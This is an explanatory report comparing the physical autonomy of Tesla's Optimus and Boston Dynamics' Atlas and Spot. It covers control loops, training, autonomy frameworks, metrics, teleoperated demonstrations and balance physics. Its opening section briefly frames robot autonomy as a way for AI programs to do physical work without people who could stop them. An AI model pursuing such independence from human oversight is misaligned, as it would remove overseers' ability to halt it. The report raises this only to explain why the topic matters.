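# Physical autonomy in the humanoid and four-legged robots of Tesla and Boston Dynamics

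## The robots, their makers and how a robot is controlled

Optimus and Atlas are humanoids, robots with two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions. Spot is a quadruped, a robot that walks on four legs. Tesla, the American electric-car company run by Elon Musk, builds Optimus and makes no quadruped. Boston Dynamics, an American robotics company owned by Hyundai Motor Group of South Korea, builds Atlas and Spot. Both companies want their robots to work in factories and on industrial sites, and eventually want the humanoids to work in homes.

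Physical autonomy is the ability to do useful physical work over long periods, including new tasks in unfamiliar places, without a person steering, rescuing or maintaining the robot. It matters outside the robotics industry because AI programs can already write and run code, send messages and operate other software, but they need a person or a machine to lift a box or replace a failed power supply. A capable enough robot could do that physical work for them. A robot that needs an operator in a headset and a technician to pick it up after a fall would help them much less, because the work would still depend on people who could stop it.

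### The three robots compared

Engineers count a robot's joints in degrees of freedom, each of which is one independent way a joint can move. A door hinge has one and a human shoulder has three. An arm needs at least six to bring its hand to any point within reach at any angle, because the hand must be able to move in three directions and turn about three axes. A leg needs only three if its foot just has to land on the right point. Spot has 12, three for each leg, and Atlas has 56.

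Boston Dynamics publishes detailed figures for Atlas in a sales document, *Atlas spec sheet* (2026), and for Spot in a technical reference, *Spot Specifications*, and on its product page, *Spot*. All of these figures are the company's own claims about its products.

| | Optimus (third generation) | Atlas (product version) | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Tesla | Boston Dynamics | Boston Dynamics |
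| Size | no confirmed figure | 1.9 m tall, 2.3 m reach | 1.1 m long, 0.5 m wide, 0.61 m high when walking |
| Weight | no confirmed figure | 90 kg | 33.8 kg with battery |
| Load | no confirmed figure | 50 kg for a moment, 30 kg sustained, 20 kg with one hand | 14 kg (product page) or 20.43 kg (technical reference) |
| Degrees of freedom | no confirmed figure | 56 | 12 |
| Battery life | no confirmed figure | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting | about 90 minutes, or 60 when it powers extra equipment |
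| Price | none published | none on the spec sheet | none on the product page |

The two figures for Spot's load do not agree, and the product page also gives the robot's length as 110 mm, which should be 1,100 mm. Spot's battery holds 564 watt-hours and lasts about 90 minutes in typical use, an average draw of 376 watts. With the motors off and the electronics on, it lasts 180 minutes, an average draw of 188 watts. On these numbers, roughly half of the energy Spot uses in typical operation goes into sensing and computing.

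Sites that list figures for the third-generation Optimus cite no Tesla specification sheet, and their figures disagree. Humanoid.Guide's directory entry *OPTIMUS GEN 3* gives a height of 180 cm, a weight of 52 kg and 80 degrees of freedom, with 25 for the hands. A Russian news item, *Маск пообещал робота, который будет убирать посуду и выносить мусор* (2026), gives 37 joints and mentions the hands separately. Excluding the hands from the first count does not reconcile the two, since it leaves 55 degrees of freedom if the 25 covers both hands and 30 if it covers each hand. Tesla has published no price for any version, according to Motor1's *Tesla Could Soon Start Taking Orders For Its Humanoid Robot*, and Tesla Mag's *Optimus*, a French dossier that reviews the company's filings, found none there either. The $20,000 price in many reports is an estimate.

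Spot is the only one of the three on general sale, and Boston Dynamics says customers have more than 1,500 of them. Atlas is called a product but is hardly on the market yet. Boston Dynamics (2026) said in January 2026 that it had already committed all of that year's units to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the Robotics Metaplant Application Center (RMAC) in Georgia, where Hyundai and Boston Dynamics train and test the robot. Other customers were to follow in early 2027. Optimus works only inside Tesla. Motor1 reported that Musk replied "No" when asked whether consumers could order one in December 2026. His target for the first deliveries outside Tesla is late 2027.

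Spot was the first of the three robots to reach the market. Robots in Life's directory page *Boston Dynamics Spot* dates its release to June 2020, which is consistent with the May 2020 date on Boston Dynamics' *Spot spec sheet* (2020). That sheet lists an average runtime of 90 minutes, the same as today. Atlas is older, having begun in the early 2010s as a project for DARPA, the research agency of the US military. For about a decade it was hydraulic, with pressurised fluid moving its joints. By 2021 this version, 1.5 m tall with 20 degrees of freedom, was running a parkour course on video, according to the encyclopedia article *Atlas (robot)*. Boston Dynamics retired it in April 2024 and introduced an all-electric Atlas, which the company's own history of the robot, Boston Dynamics (2026), describes as the start of the commercial effort. A research model 1.75 m tall worked in a Hyundai factory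 in October 2025, as The Decoder reported, and the larger product version followed in January 2026. Tesla announced Optimus as a concept in 2021 and showed two prototypes in September 2022. According to IEEE Spectrum's *For Better or Worse, Tesla Bot Is Exactly What We Expected*, one walked using what Tesla called "semi-off-the-shelf actuators" (an actuator is the motor and gearing that move a joint), while the other had actuators of Tesla's own design and could not yet walk. A slimmer second generation with better hands appeared on video in December 2023. Images of the third generation surfaced in September 2026, before any official unveiling, according to Ubergizmo's *Leaked Tesla Optimus Humanoid Robot Gen 3 Cleaner Look* (2026). On 21 October Tesla announced the first production-quality robots from its plant in Fremont, California, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus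 Robot Production* (2026). Tesla planned to show the third generation at a trade meeting in California on 1 and 2 December, but in the days around the meeting the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews could find no detailed press account of how the robot had performed, as it reported in *機器人管家12月買不到！馬斯克一字打槍「No」 家用版最快明年底*.

Hyundai bought 80 percent of Boston Dynamics from the Japanese investor SoftBank in 2021 for $880 million. In July 2026 SoftBank exercised an option to sell its last 9.65 percent. At that point Hyundai Motor held 28 percent and the group's chair, Chung Euisun, held 22.6 percent in his own name, with the rest spread over other companies of the group, according to The Korea Herald's *Hyundai Motor Group to take full control of Boston Dynamics*. A filing of 17 November 2026 showed that the sale was complete, and Chung and the Hyundai companies now own all of Boston Dynamics, according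 to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor takes full ownership of Boston Dynamics*. Many articles from early 2026 call Hyundai the "majority shareholder", which is now out of date.

Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, is the main early customer for Atlas and supplies the robot's actuators through its parts company, Hyundai Mobis. Hyundai's use of Atlas in its own plants is therefore weaker evidence that the robot is useful than a purchase by an unrelated manufacturer would be. The same is true of Tesla's use of Optimus in its factories. Both companies also have a large financial stake in their robots' success. Boston Dynamics lost 626.6 billion won on revenue of 136 billion won in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times. Infobae's *Elon Musk quiere que Tesla fabrique un Cybercab cada 10 segundos* (2026) reports that Musk told Tesla's shareholders on 3 December 2026 that Optimus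 could one day bring in 80 percent of the company's revenue.

### One command through the control loop

When a worker tells a humanoid robot to "pick up that part", the robot has to turn the command into coordinated motion in dozens of joints. Its control software repeatedly measures, estimates, chooses a small movement and carries it out. It works in this loop, rather than planning the whole motion in advance, because the part may be heavier than it looks, the floor may be slippery, or someone may walk past.

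The measurements come from sensors, including cameras that supply images of the shelf and the part. According to Boston Dynamics, Atlas has touch sensors in its fingers and palms and cameras that cover 360 degrees. Robots of this kind also measure the angle of each joint, and an inertial sensor in the body measures tilt and acceleration.

The software uses these readings to compute a state estimate, which is its best current guess at where the body and limbs are, how fast they are moving and where the part is relative to the hand. The estimate is uncertain because every sensor has a small error and some readings are missing when the robot needs them. For instance, the hand blocks the cameras' view of the part as the fingers close on it, so the software has to estimate the part's position from the last clear image and from touch.

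The estimate goes to the policy, together with the instruction. A policy is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns sensor readings into movement commands. A cyclist's habits are a fair comparison: the bicycle tips to the left, the hands turn the bar to the left, and no rule passes through the rider's mind. In a neural network the habit sits in a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that nobody writes by hand. (Some policies take camera images directly and do without a separate state estimate for the part.)

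What comes out of the policy is a set of joint commands, often a target angle for each degree of freedom. For the whole of Atlas that could mean up to 56 numbers at every step. A simple controller at each joint then works out how hard the motor should push. A common formula in legged robots is

torque = *k* × (target angle − measured angle) − *d* × (joint speed)

where torque is turning force, *k* sets how stiffly the joint pulls towards its target and *d* damps the motion so that it does not overshoot. If the part is heavier than expected, the arm sags, the gap between target and measured angle widens, and the torque rises by itself. The actuator turns this figure into motion. Its electric motor spins fast but weakly, and the gearing trades speed for force: an ideal 50-to-1 gear gives fifty times the torque at a fiftieth of the speed. Then the sensors take new readings, and the loop begins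 again.

Musk has explained the difficulty with an example about an apple, reported in C5N's *Promete cambiar la historia de la humanidad*. Someone asks Optimus to take an apple from a table, and another person moves the apple as the robot reaches for it. A robot that only plays back a fixed movement would miss it. With a working loop, the next images show the apple's new position, the robot updates its estimate, and the policy redirects the arm. Musk described adjusting to unforeseen changes like this as the main obstacle Tesla still faces. Boston Dynamics demonstrated a version of the loop on the electric Atlas in 2024 with irregularly shaped parts. The company lists its components as a machine-learning vision model that detects and locates objects, a specialised policy for grasping, and continuous tracking of whatever the robot is handling.

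The steps run at very different speeds. Boston Dynamics' specification sheets list no rates, but legged robots tend to follow a common pattern. The electronics at each motor correct its output a thousand times a second or more. A policy for walking or balance typically issues new joint targets tens to a few hundred times a second. Cameras deliver perhaps 30 images a second, and the software that finds the part runs at that rate or somewhat slower. The robot can take a second or longer to work out which part the worker meant by "that" and in what order to do the job, but it may need to do this only once.

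A stumbling robot has less than a second to react, so the fast part of the control loop handles balance. Even a robot with sure footing has little time to respond to obstacles. Spot walks at up to 1.6 metres per second, and its depth cameras reach about 2 m according to Boston Dynamics' technical reference and 4 m according to the product page. At full speed, it reaches an obstacle between 1.25 and 2.5 seconds after the obstacle comes into range.

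A large general-purpose AI model fits at the slow end of a robot's control system. Engadget's *Boston Dynamics unveils production-ready version of Atlas robot at CES 2026* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind is receiving Atlas robots to build its Gemini Robotics models into them. Such a model might pick out the right part and break the job into stages. It is generally too slow to keep a robot upright, so faster software underneath has to do that. The model's speed is limited partly by the computing power that a robot can carry. Atlas uses Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder. Tesla intends to put its AI5 chip, which has about ten times the computing power of AI4, into Optimus around April 2027, according to Tesla Mag.

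### How a policy gets its skills

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error against a numerical reward. A robot might earn points for every second it stays upright and lose points for every fall. Robot makers run most of the attempts in simulation, where thousands of virtual robots can train at once and falls cause no damage.

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded demonstrations by people. The demonstrator often uses teleoperation, controlling the robot remotely in real time, while a computer records the camera footage and the joints' movements.

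Boston Dynamics says that in 2025 it prepared Atlas for factory work using both reinforcement learning in simulation and imitation learning from teleoperated demonstrations. For reinforcement learning, an engineer has to build the simulation and define the reward, after which more practice takes mainly computer time. In imitation learning, a person has to spend time on each further demonstration and on each new task that the existing recordings do not cover.

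## What counts as acting without human control

People watching a robot hand someone a drink cannot see where its movement commands come from. An engineer in another room may be sending them, the robot may be playing back a recorded movement, or a policy may be working out the commands from camera images. These look much the same from a few metres away, but a recorded movement does not adjust when the guest steps to one side, and a remotely controlled robot cannot continue once the engineer goes home.

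### Five cases

When a teleoperated robot serves a drink, the remote operator decides what to do, judges where the cup is and notices when the guest has hold of it. Software usually still does part of the work, because nobody can command dozens of joints at once. In a humanoid, it typically keeps the robot balanced while the operator steers the arms and hands. A good performance under teleoperation is therefore evidence about the motors, hands and balance, but hardly any evidence about whether the robot could have served the drink alone.

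Scripted motion is movement fixed in advance and played back, with or without automatic balance corrections. Nobody has to touch the controls during the performance. For example, a robot scripted to serve a drink holds out the cup at the same spot and moment whether or not a guest is standing there.

When a robot uses a learned policy to perform a rehearsed task under supervision, the policy computes each movement from sensor data. The robot can reach for a cup ten centimetres from its usual place. But engineers chose the task, trained the policy on it and set up the table much as it was in training, and they stand by to stop the robot or clean up.

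In independent work within a known site, the robot does its regular job for hours or days without engineers or anyone else watching, in a building that it has a map of or that people have arranged for it. It has to notice its own mistakes and correct most of them, such as by picking up a cup it has dropped. It also has to go round a chair in the aisle and get back to the charger in time. Of the three robots, Spot on its inspection rounds is the best candidate for this.

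A robot that works independently on new tasks in new places must also do without preparation. For example, it might be sent to clear up after a party in a house it has never been in, with no map, no recordings of anyone handling these particular glasses, and no technician nearby. Full physical autonomy means being able to keep doing such work over long periods. Musk has set much the same standard. According to Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk's target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder*, he said at an event for Tesla fans in October 2026 that real AI means a robot can cope when shown something it has never seen. *Robots Still Suck*, ChinaTalk's report from a robot-learning conference held in Austin, Texas, in November 2026, concludes that machines of this kind are still a long way off.

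Each case describes a stretch of behaviour, so one robot can go through several in an afternoon. Different cases can also apply to parts of the same robot at once, such as when a policy controls the legs and an operator controls the hands. Dances and fights are harder to classify. Engineers may use reinforcement learning to train a policy that performs a fixed routine without falling over, and a company can truthfully call the result AI. It still counts as scripted motion here, because the sequence of steps or punches stays the same whatever happens around the robot.

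### Three axes instead of one level

In 2003, a working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out to define levels of autonomy roughly like those the car industry uses for driving systems. The levels were meant to cover drones, ground robots, boats and every other powered machine that acts on the physical world with nobody aboard. Four years and 17 workshops later, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, published a scheme with three separate axes instead of a single scale. By then the group had renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability".

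They define autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act to reach the goals people assign it. A robot can therefore count as autonomous without choosing its goals, as long as it can reach them by itself.

The first axis is mission complexity. A job scores higher if it has a tight deadline, demands precision, needs coordination with other machines or people, or depends on knowledge the robot lacks at the start. Sorting mixed parts into the right slots before the production line needs them is much more complex than carrying one bin along a corridor.

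Environmental complexity covers the terrain, light, weather, obstacles, and radio interference around the robot, and above all how much the surroundings change while it works. Huang and colleagues note that positioning aids such as GPS or fixed markers make an environment simpler. Putting markers on a factory floor therefore makes the robot's job easier without making the robot more capable, and the same robot may be unable to locate itself in a building without them.

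The remaining axis, human independence, is what most people mean by autonomy. It rises as the robot senses and interprets more of what matters and makes more of the plan itself. One possible metric is the percentage of a mission that the onboard processors plan and carry out. However, the working group admitted that how to measure these abilities was still an open question.

Huang and colleagues use a washing machine to explain why they wanted three axes. The machine runs a whole wash cycle without human help, but nobody would call it highly autonomous, because its task is narrow and its environment is limited to the inside of a drum.

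A single index could be made by taking a weighted average of the three scores, which the working group thought would probably oversimplify. Some invented scores out of ten show the trouble. With equal weights,

index = (mission complexity + environmental complexity + human independence) ÷ 3

If the washing machine scores 1 for mission, 1 for environment and 10 for independence, its index is 4. A humanoid that serves drinks in a noisy crowd while an engineer controls it might score 5, 7 and 0, which also gives an index of 4. A robot that scores 4 on everything has the same index, and might be one that moves boxes in a tidy warehouse and calls for help a few times a day. A buyer who knows only that a robot is "level 4" on such a scale cannot tell which of these kinds of machine it is, and neither can someone worried about what it might do without human control.

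The five cases also differ on the three axes. Teleoperation can involve a hard task and a hard environment, but the robot's independence is close to zero. Scripted motion needs little human help during the performance, but the task and surroundings barely vary, so a dancing robot has a profile similar to the washing machine's. A supervised policy scores higher than a script on task and environment, but the staff around it limit its independence. A robot on a known site has high independence but works in a limited environment. Only new tasks in new places require high scores on all three axes.

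ALFUS has limits. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* points out that it is a model for combining other measurements, not a test, so someone still has to take those measurements. Its axes also overlap, since a crowded room makes both the task and the surroundings more difficult. The working group drew its early lists of what makes a mission complex largely from military needs, so entries such as adversaries and rules of engagement have little relevance to a car plant.

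A writer in eVTOL News, an aviation publication, rejects the idea of degrees of autonomy and argues that, for a given task, either the system acts alone or someone supervises it. This distinction is useful for a single task at a single moment, because it rules out calling a robot "partly autonomous" at pouring drinks when a person is guiding its hand. It works less well for a whole job. A day in a factory contains hundreds of small tasks, and a person may supervise ten of them, so the robot's autonomy over the day is still a matter of degree, measured by the share of tasks it does unsupervised.

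### Two measures and what a company has to disclose

Two numbers would tell outsiders most of what they need to know about a robot's independence:

success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

mean time between interventions = hours of operation ÷ number of interventions

An intervention is any time a person must take over, reset, free or repair the robot. If a robot succeeds in 180 of 200 attempts to load a part, and people intervene five times over 40 hours of this work, its success rate is 90 percent and its mean time between interventions is eight hours.

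A robot with a higher success rate can still need human help more often. One that drops one part in ten but picks it up again will seldom need anyone, while one that succeeds 99 times in a hundred but falls over on the hundredth will need a technician after every failure. Under teleoperation, the time between interventions is effectively zero because the operator intervenes continuously.

A success rate is informative only if the company reports the number of attempts and counts all of them. A robot that fails 26 percent of the time would still succeed ten times in a row about 5 percent of the time. For a run of a hundred successes to be equally likely, the failure rate would have to be about 3 percent. The company also has to define success, including whether a part inserted crooked counts, give the time taken, and disclose whether anyone rearranged the objects between attempts. To distinguish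 a rehearsed task from a new one, the most important detail is whether the objects and the room in the test also appeared in the training data.

Published benchmarks allow some comparison between systems by giving them all the same tasks. RoboDojo, for example, tests how well AI models control a pair of robotic arms. ChinaTalk reports that Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, succeeded 64.9 percent of the time, far more often than many models built specifically for robots. This result does not transfer to Optimus or Atlas, which must handle objects while standing on two legs and in places not designed as tests.

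Videos are weaker evidence than either measure. Robotics start-ups prefer them to live shows because they can edit out the failures, according to WBUR's *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics unveil humanoid robot Atlas at CES* (2026), an Associated Press story. A polished clip shows one success out of an unknown number of attempts. It may also show physical help without pointing it out. In a 2024 Tesla video, Optimus sorted battery cells while tethered to an overhead support rig, according to Jacobs's *Tesla's Austin Gigafactory becomes a training site for Optimus robots* (2026).

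When a company reports the time between interventions, the main thing to disclose is what it counts as an intervention. Mint's *Inside Elon Musk's Optimus robot project*, based partly on interviews with former employees, reports that Tesla has had Optimus robots walk laps around its offices to learn navigation, and that when one fell, an engineer sometimes had to wheel over a hoist to pick it up. Even if nobody was steering the robot when it fell, lifting it with the hoist was an intervention. Remote help is also an intervention. Musk told Tesla's shareholders on 3 December 2026 that remote operators currently take over when a Cybercab, the company's driverless taxi, gets stuck on the road, according to Sözcü's *Otomotiv devi fabrikalarında seri üretime geçiyor* (2026). A log that recorded only technician visits would omit these remote takeovers.

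The company also has to give the total hours and the number of robots, and state whether the hours include charging and standing idle. Otherwise, a robot that works for one hour and waits for seven could be reported as operating for eight. The figure also needs a description of the site, because people can intervene beforehand by clearing the floor or lining up the parts.

### Who controlled the robots in public

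Press accounts of the best-known demonstrations give neither measure, so outsiders can at most work out who or what was in control.

| When and where | What the robots did | Who or what controlled them | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Burbank | Optimus served drinks and played games with guests | engineers in body suits and headsets | teleoperation |
| October 2024, Burbank | five Optimus robots danced | a prepared program | scripted motion |
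| October 2025, online video and film premiere | Optimus did kung fu | software, according to Musk | probably scripted motion |
| December 2025, Miami | Optimus handed out water and fell over | unknown | undecided, with teleoperation the main suspicion |
| January 2026, Las Vegas | Atlas got up, walked and waved | an engineer nearby | teleoperation |
| January 2026, Las Vegas | several Spots danced in time | presumably a prepared routine | scripted motion |
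| November 2026, Austin | Optimus handed out snacks | a person at a distance | teleoperation |

The Burbank party followed Tesla's presentation of the Cybercab on a film-studio lot. Optimus robots in cowboy hats and bow ties worked the bar. The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024) reported that Nancy Tengler, who runs an investment firm, thought Optimus had stolen the show. Tesla did not advertise that people were controlling the robots, and guests found out by asking. According to Quartz, Robert Scoble, an AI enthusiast, filmed himself asking one robot's operator whether it was doing anything by itself. SlashGear's *Tesla Robot Takes A Tumble After Teleoperator Crashes Out* recounts that he then posted that "a human is remote assisting", and that analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley also concluded that the robots had relied on teleoperation. At least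 one robot told guests that a human was assisting it and that it was not yet fully autonomous, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (2025).

The fullest description came later, from people who had been there and were interviewed for the article in Mint. The operators wore body suits and virtual-reality headsets. Each robot also had an engineer with a laptop and others standing nearby to monitor its physical condition. Quartz wrote that Tesla employees had controlled the robots the whole time. This fits the robots at the bar, but the five on the dance floor performed a programmed routine to Haddaway's "What Is Love".

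The kung fu is harder to classify. In October 2025 a video on X showed Optimus practising martial arts, and Musk replied to the post that this was "AI, not tele-operated". The same month a robot squared up to the actor Jared Leto at the Hollywood premiere of *Tron: Ares*. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Musk telling investors that nobody was controlling it, while Mint describes the fight as choreographed. Both can be true, because Musk's statement, if accurate, rules out an operator but not a fixed sequence that ignored what Leto did. An opponent who departed from the routine would have shown whether the robot was reacting. Without that test, and with only Musk's word that there was no operator, the most likely reading of the premiere is scripted motion backed by a learned policy for balance. The video gives no good reason to classify the kung fu any higher.

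In early December 2025, an Optimus was handing out bottles of water at a Tesla event in Miami called "Autonomy Visualized" when it knocked some bottles off the table, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. A video of the fall reached Reddit, where people noticed that the gesture resembled someone taking off a headset, which suggested that a remote operator may have been controlling the robot. This explanation is a reasonable guess given what Tesla did in Burbank, but SlashGear presented it as fact in a headline. Tesla did not respond to questions from *Fortune*, where Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the fall, and neither the company nor Musk had commented when BGR published *Tesla Optimus Robot's Public Failure Has To Be Seen To Be Believed*.

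The robot could also, in principle, have learned the gesture from its training data, because Tesla has trained its robots on recordings of workers in headsets, who may make the same gesture at the end of a session. Nobody outside Tesla can tell from the video which explanation is right. In either case, the robot failed at its task and could not recover, which would count as an intervention under any reasonable definition.

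Boston Dynamics was open about using a pilot at its own live show. On 5 January 2026, before the CES technology fair in Las Vegas, Atlas picked itself up from the floor of a hotel ballroom and walked around the stage for several minutes, waving and swivelling its head, while an engineer piloted it from nearby. Zachary Jackowski, the company's general manager for humanoids, said that in real use Atlas would move around on its own, according to WBUR, which did not report how much the pilot controlled. Steering a robot while its policies handle every step is much less control than working its fingers, but a person still decided where Atlas went, so the demonstration was teleoperated.

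In ALFUS, Huang and colleagues distinguish the mode in which a person is operating a robot from the level of autonomy the robot can reach. A robot capable of autonomy can still be run by remote control for an evening, and a company showing a 90 kg machine to a live audience has good reason to do so. The CES show therefore does not establish whether Atlas needs a pilot, and the product version of Atlas appeared there only as a static model. Evidence that Atlas can do without a pilot has to come from its factory work.

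At a robotics conference in Austin in November 2026, Optimus handed out packets of snacks. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts Tesla's Optimus Robot Will Wash, Dry and Put Away* describes this as a sign that the robot can handle small objects, but also reports that a human was controlling it remotely, without naming a source for that claim. If that is correct, the demonstration showed what the robot's hand could do with a person controlling it. A remote operator could have handled three tasks that, according to a reader's post on the Russian site Naked Science, the robot would otherwise have had to do itself: choose which part of the packet to grip, adjust the arm to where the person was standing, and decide when to open its fingers.

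Less is known about Optimus's other appearances. It scooped popcorn at the opening of Tesla's Hollywood diner in July 2025, went to an electronics fair in Shanghai in March 2026 and was due to pose for photographs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon that April. Teslarati's *Tesla is sending its humanoid Optimus robot to the Boston Marathon* (2026) lists all three but does not specify who controlled the robot. In a filmed encounter with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, Optimus was asked where to find a Coca-Cola. It replied that it had no real-time information and offered to take him to the kitchen. A third person then asked for more room because the robot was "a little paranoid" about space, according to Infobae's *¿Dónde hay una Coca-Cola?* (2026). If nobody was steering, Optimus was running a supervised policy, with a minder on hand to manage the people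 around it.

Of the promotional material, a Tesla video from May 2025 comes closest to showing a supervised learned policy. An engineer gives spoken orders, and Optimus puts rubbish in a bin, vacuums, cleans up crumbs and takes a car part out of a box. Tesla claims that the robot chose its movements and learned all these tasks from videos of people, but the company is describing its own clip and doesn't give the number of attempts.

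### The December summit and the promised video

Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that on 21 October 2026 Musk told investors that within a month or two Tesla would publish a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had preprogrammed, and complained that rivals' scripted routines would not hold up in the real world. Earlier that month he had said, "Any complicated looking robot demo, it's a canned demo." By that standard, the kung fu at the premiere would be canned too. He repeated the promise of a video at another Austin event in November, according to *Роботов Tesla Optimus отправят добывать полезные ископаемые и перерабатывать руду* (2026).

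The organisers of the Humanoids Summit, held in San Mateo, California, on 1 and 2 December, announced in mid-November that Optimus would be there but did not specify which generation, according to *Tesla Aktie*, an article on a German investors' website. That article mentions an appearance by Optimus but does not describe what the robot did or who controlled it. EconoTimes' *Humanoid Robotics Summit Draws 3,000 as Industry Targets Commercial Use* (2026) covers the talks and exhibitors but mentions no demonstration by Optimus or Atlas. Its picture of visitors watching a two-legged robot is AI-generated, according to the caption. Neither article gives enough detail to place anything from the summit in one of the five cases.

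Around the same time, Musk showed a new computer program called "Groktimus", which combines Tesla's vision technology with Grok, the AI model from his company xAI, to operate a computer and play games in real time. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) presents it as a display of technology meant for controlling Optimus in general. Playing a game on a screen involves seeing and reacting quickly, but not dealing with friction, weight or a packet that slips, and a mistake causes no damage.

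At the shareholders' meeting on 3 December, Musk talked about production and revenue. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026) mentions no Optimus demonstration or new video. Musk had given himself two months, until about 21 December, so his promise was not yet overdue.

Tesla intends to hold the demonstration once it is confident that the results reflect what the robot can really do, according to *Маск пообещал робота, который будет убирать посуду и выносить мусор*. That is sensible, but it means that even a genuine video would show the public an attempt Tesla has chosen. The video would be much stronger evidence if someone from outside the company picked the objects and the room on the day, and if Tesla published every attempt uncut. Musk himself said on the October call that the AI still needed a lot of work before the robot would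 be really useful in open-ended tasks, according to La Opinión's *Tesla fabrica Optimus en California, pero ¿para qué servirá?* (2026).

### When teleoperation counts as training

Robot makers can fairly answer complaints about teleoperation by saying that it produces training data, so its use doesn't mean a project has failed. Recordings of operators at work make up most of the data behind the leading approach to robot learning, according to ChinaTalk, and Boston Dynamics uses them for Atlas.

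However, the recordings do not make it any less misleading for a company to let party guests believe that a robot is acting alone. Boston Dynamics avoided this problem in Las Vegas by saying that Atlas had a pilot.

The reply also does not show that the robot is becoming more independent. To show that, the company has to record the sessions, train on them, and then demonstrate the robot doing the same task without an operator, at a published success rate and with cups, people and rooms that were not in the recordings. Tesla has not yet publicly done this for handing things to people. Operators controlled Optimus behind the bar in 2024, and an operator reportedly still controlled it when it handed out snacks in 2026. None of the press accounts mentions that Tesla used either event for training. The reply has also become less convincing for Tesla because, as Jacobs reports, the company had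 moved by early 2026 from motion-capture suits and teleoperation to cameras that workers wear, which yield more data for less effort.

Safety may be a better defence of the operator in Austin. Huang and colleagues suggest that a mission becomes riskier as the gap widens between what it requires and what the system can do. Working in a crowd of strangers reaching for snacks demands a lot of a robot, and a human operator is an easy way to close the gap. But a company that gives this reason also concedes that its robot can't meet those demands alone.

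## Balance and whole-body movement

A two-legged robot needs balance corrections faster than an operator can send them, so balance is the physical skill that most needs to be autonomous.

### Why two legs are unstable

Engineers often treat a standing robot as an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a stick that can tip about its foot. *Dynamic Walkng of Legged Machines* (2018) credits Kajita and Tani with introducing the linear version of this model in 1991. The model replaces the robot with a single mass that stays at a constant height, and it ignores any swinging of the arms. The mass then accelerates horizontally according to

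acceleration = (*g* ÷ *h*) × (*x* − *p*)

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²), *h* is the height of the centre of mass and *x* is its horizontal position. The centre of pressure, *p*, is the point under the feet where the push of the ground effectively acts. If *p* stays put, a bigger lean produces a bigger acceleration away from it, so the lean grows roughly as

lean after time *t* = initial lean × e^(*t*/*T*), with *T* = √(*h* ÷ *g*)

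For a centre of mass 1 m above the ground, which is about right for a humanoid of Atlas's size, *T* is about 0.32 seconds and the lean doubles about every 0.22 seconds. A lean of 1 cm becomes 2 cm after 0.22 seconds, 4 cm after 0.44 and 16 cm in under 0.9. (A robot that starts from rest gets there about 0.2 seconds later, because only half of its initial lean belongs to the growing part of the solution.)

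The robot can fight the lean by shifting the centre of pressure. When it presses down with its toes, the ground pushes the mass back. But the centre of pressure always lies inside the area of contact, as *Balance control using both ZMP and COM height variations* (2017) points out, so the length of the foot limits how much this can achieve. Speed matters as well. The capture point, the place where the robot should step in order to come to a stop, is

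capture point = *x* + *T* × speed

*Koopman DCM* (2026) traces this interpretation to biomechanics work by Hof and colleagues. A shove that sets the robot moving forwards at 0.5 m/s puts the capture point 16 cm ahead of its centre of mass. The ankles can stop the fall if the foot extends that far; otherwise the robot has to step.

A humanoid therefore has little time to sense a lean and correct it. The lean grows by 6 percent during a delay of 20 milliseconds and by 37 percent during one of 100 milliseconds. The motors also have to be strong. Holding a 90 kg robot at a lean of 10 cm takes about 88 newton-metres of torque, and pushing it upright takes more. A humanoid that loses power while standing will usually fall.

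Balancing is easier on four legs, although Spot tips faster than a humanoid because its centre of mass is lower, just as a pencil is harder to balance on a fingertip than a broom. If its centre of mass is about half a metre up, *T* is only 0.23 seconds. But the large area between Spot's feet gives the centre of pressure much more room to move, and Spot can lift one foot and stand on the other three. When it trots, however, only two diagonally opposite feet touch the ground at a time. The area of support shrinks to little more than a line, so Spot has to balance actively too.

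### Planning forces a moment ahead

In model predictive control, the robot repeatedly works out the best forces to apply over a short predicted future. One cycle runs as follows:

1. The controller takes the latest estimate of the robot's position and speed.
2. Using a simplified model of the body, it predicts how the robot would move over a short horizon, often about a second, under different forces at the feet.
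3. It searches for the sequence of forces that best follows the intended movement without wasting effort.
4. It applies only the first small part of that sequence, takes new measurements and starts again.

A typical version of the third step is to minimise, over all the moments in the horizon,

sum of (predicted motion − intended motion)² + *w* × (force)²

where *w* sets how much effort counts against accuracy. The forces must also obey physical limits. A foot can push on the floor but not pull on it, and its sideways push cannot exceed the downward push times the friction coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.6 and 900 newtons pressing down, the foot slips if the sideways force goes above 540 newtons.

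*Optimization-Based Control for Dynamic Legged Robots* (Wensing, Posa and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, explains that a legged robot's many joints and changing contacts with the ground together make the full control problem too hard to solve while the robot is moving. Engineers therefore simplify their model of the body or decide beforehand when each foot will touch the ground.

Boston Dynamics used this method for the parkour and dance videos that made the older Atlas famous, including the 2020 dance to "Do You Love Me?" by The Contours. Its engineers started with animated movements, which a predictive planner adjusted as the robot performed them. A second layer of software calculated what each joint had to do. *ZEST* (Sleiman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper from Boston Dynamics and the Robotics and AI Institute (RAI Institute), a research laboratory in Massachusetts,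 describes this arrangement and its strengths. A well-tuned controller can follow many different movements without new training, and engineers can inspect how it calculates each movement. It works less well when the model is wrong or the contacts are complicated.

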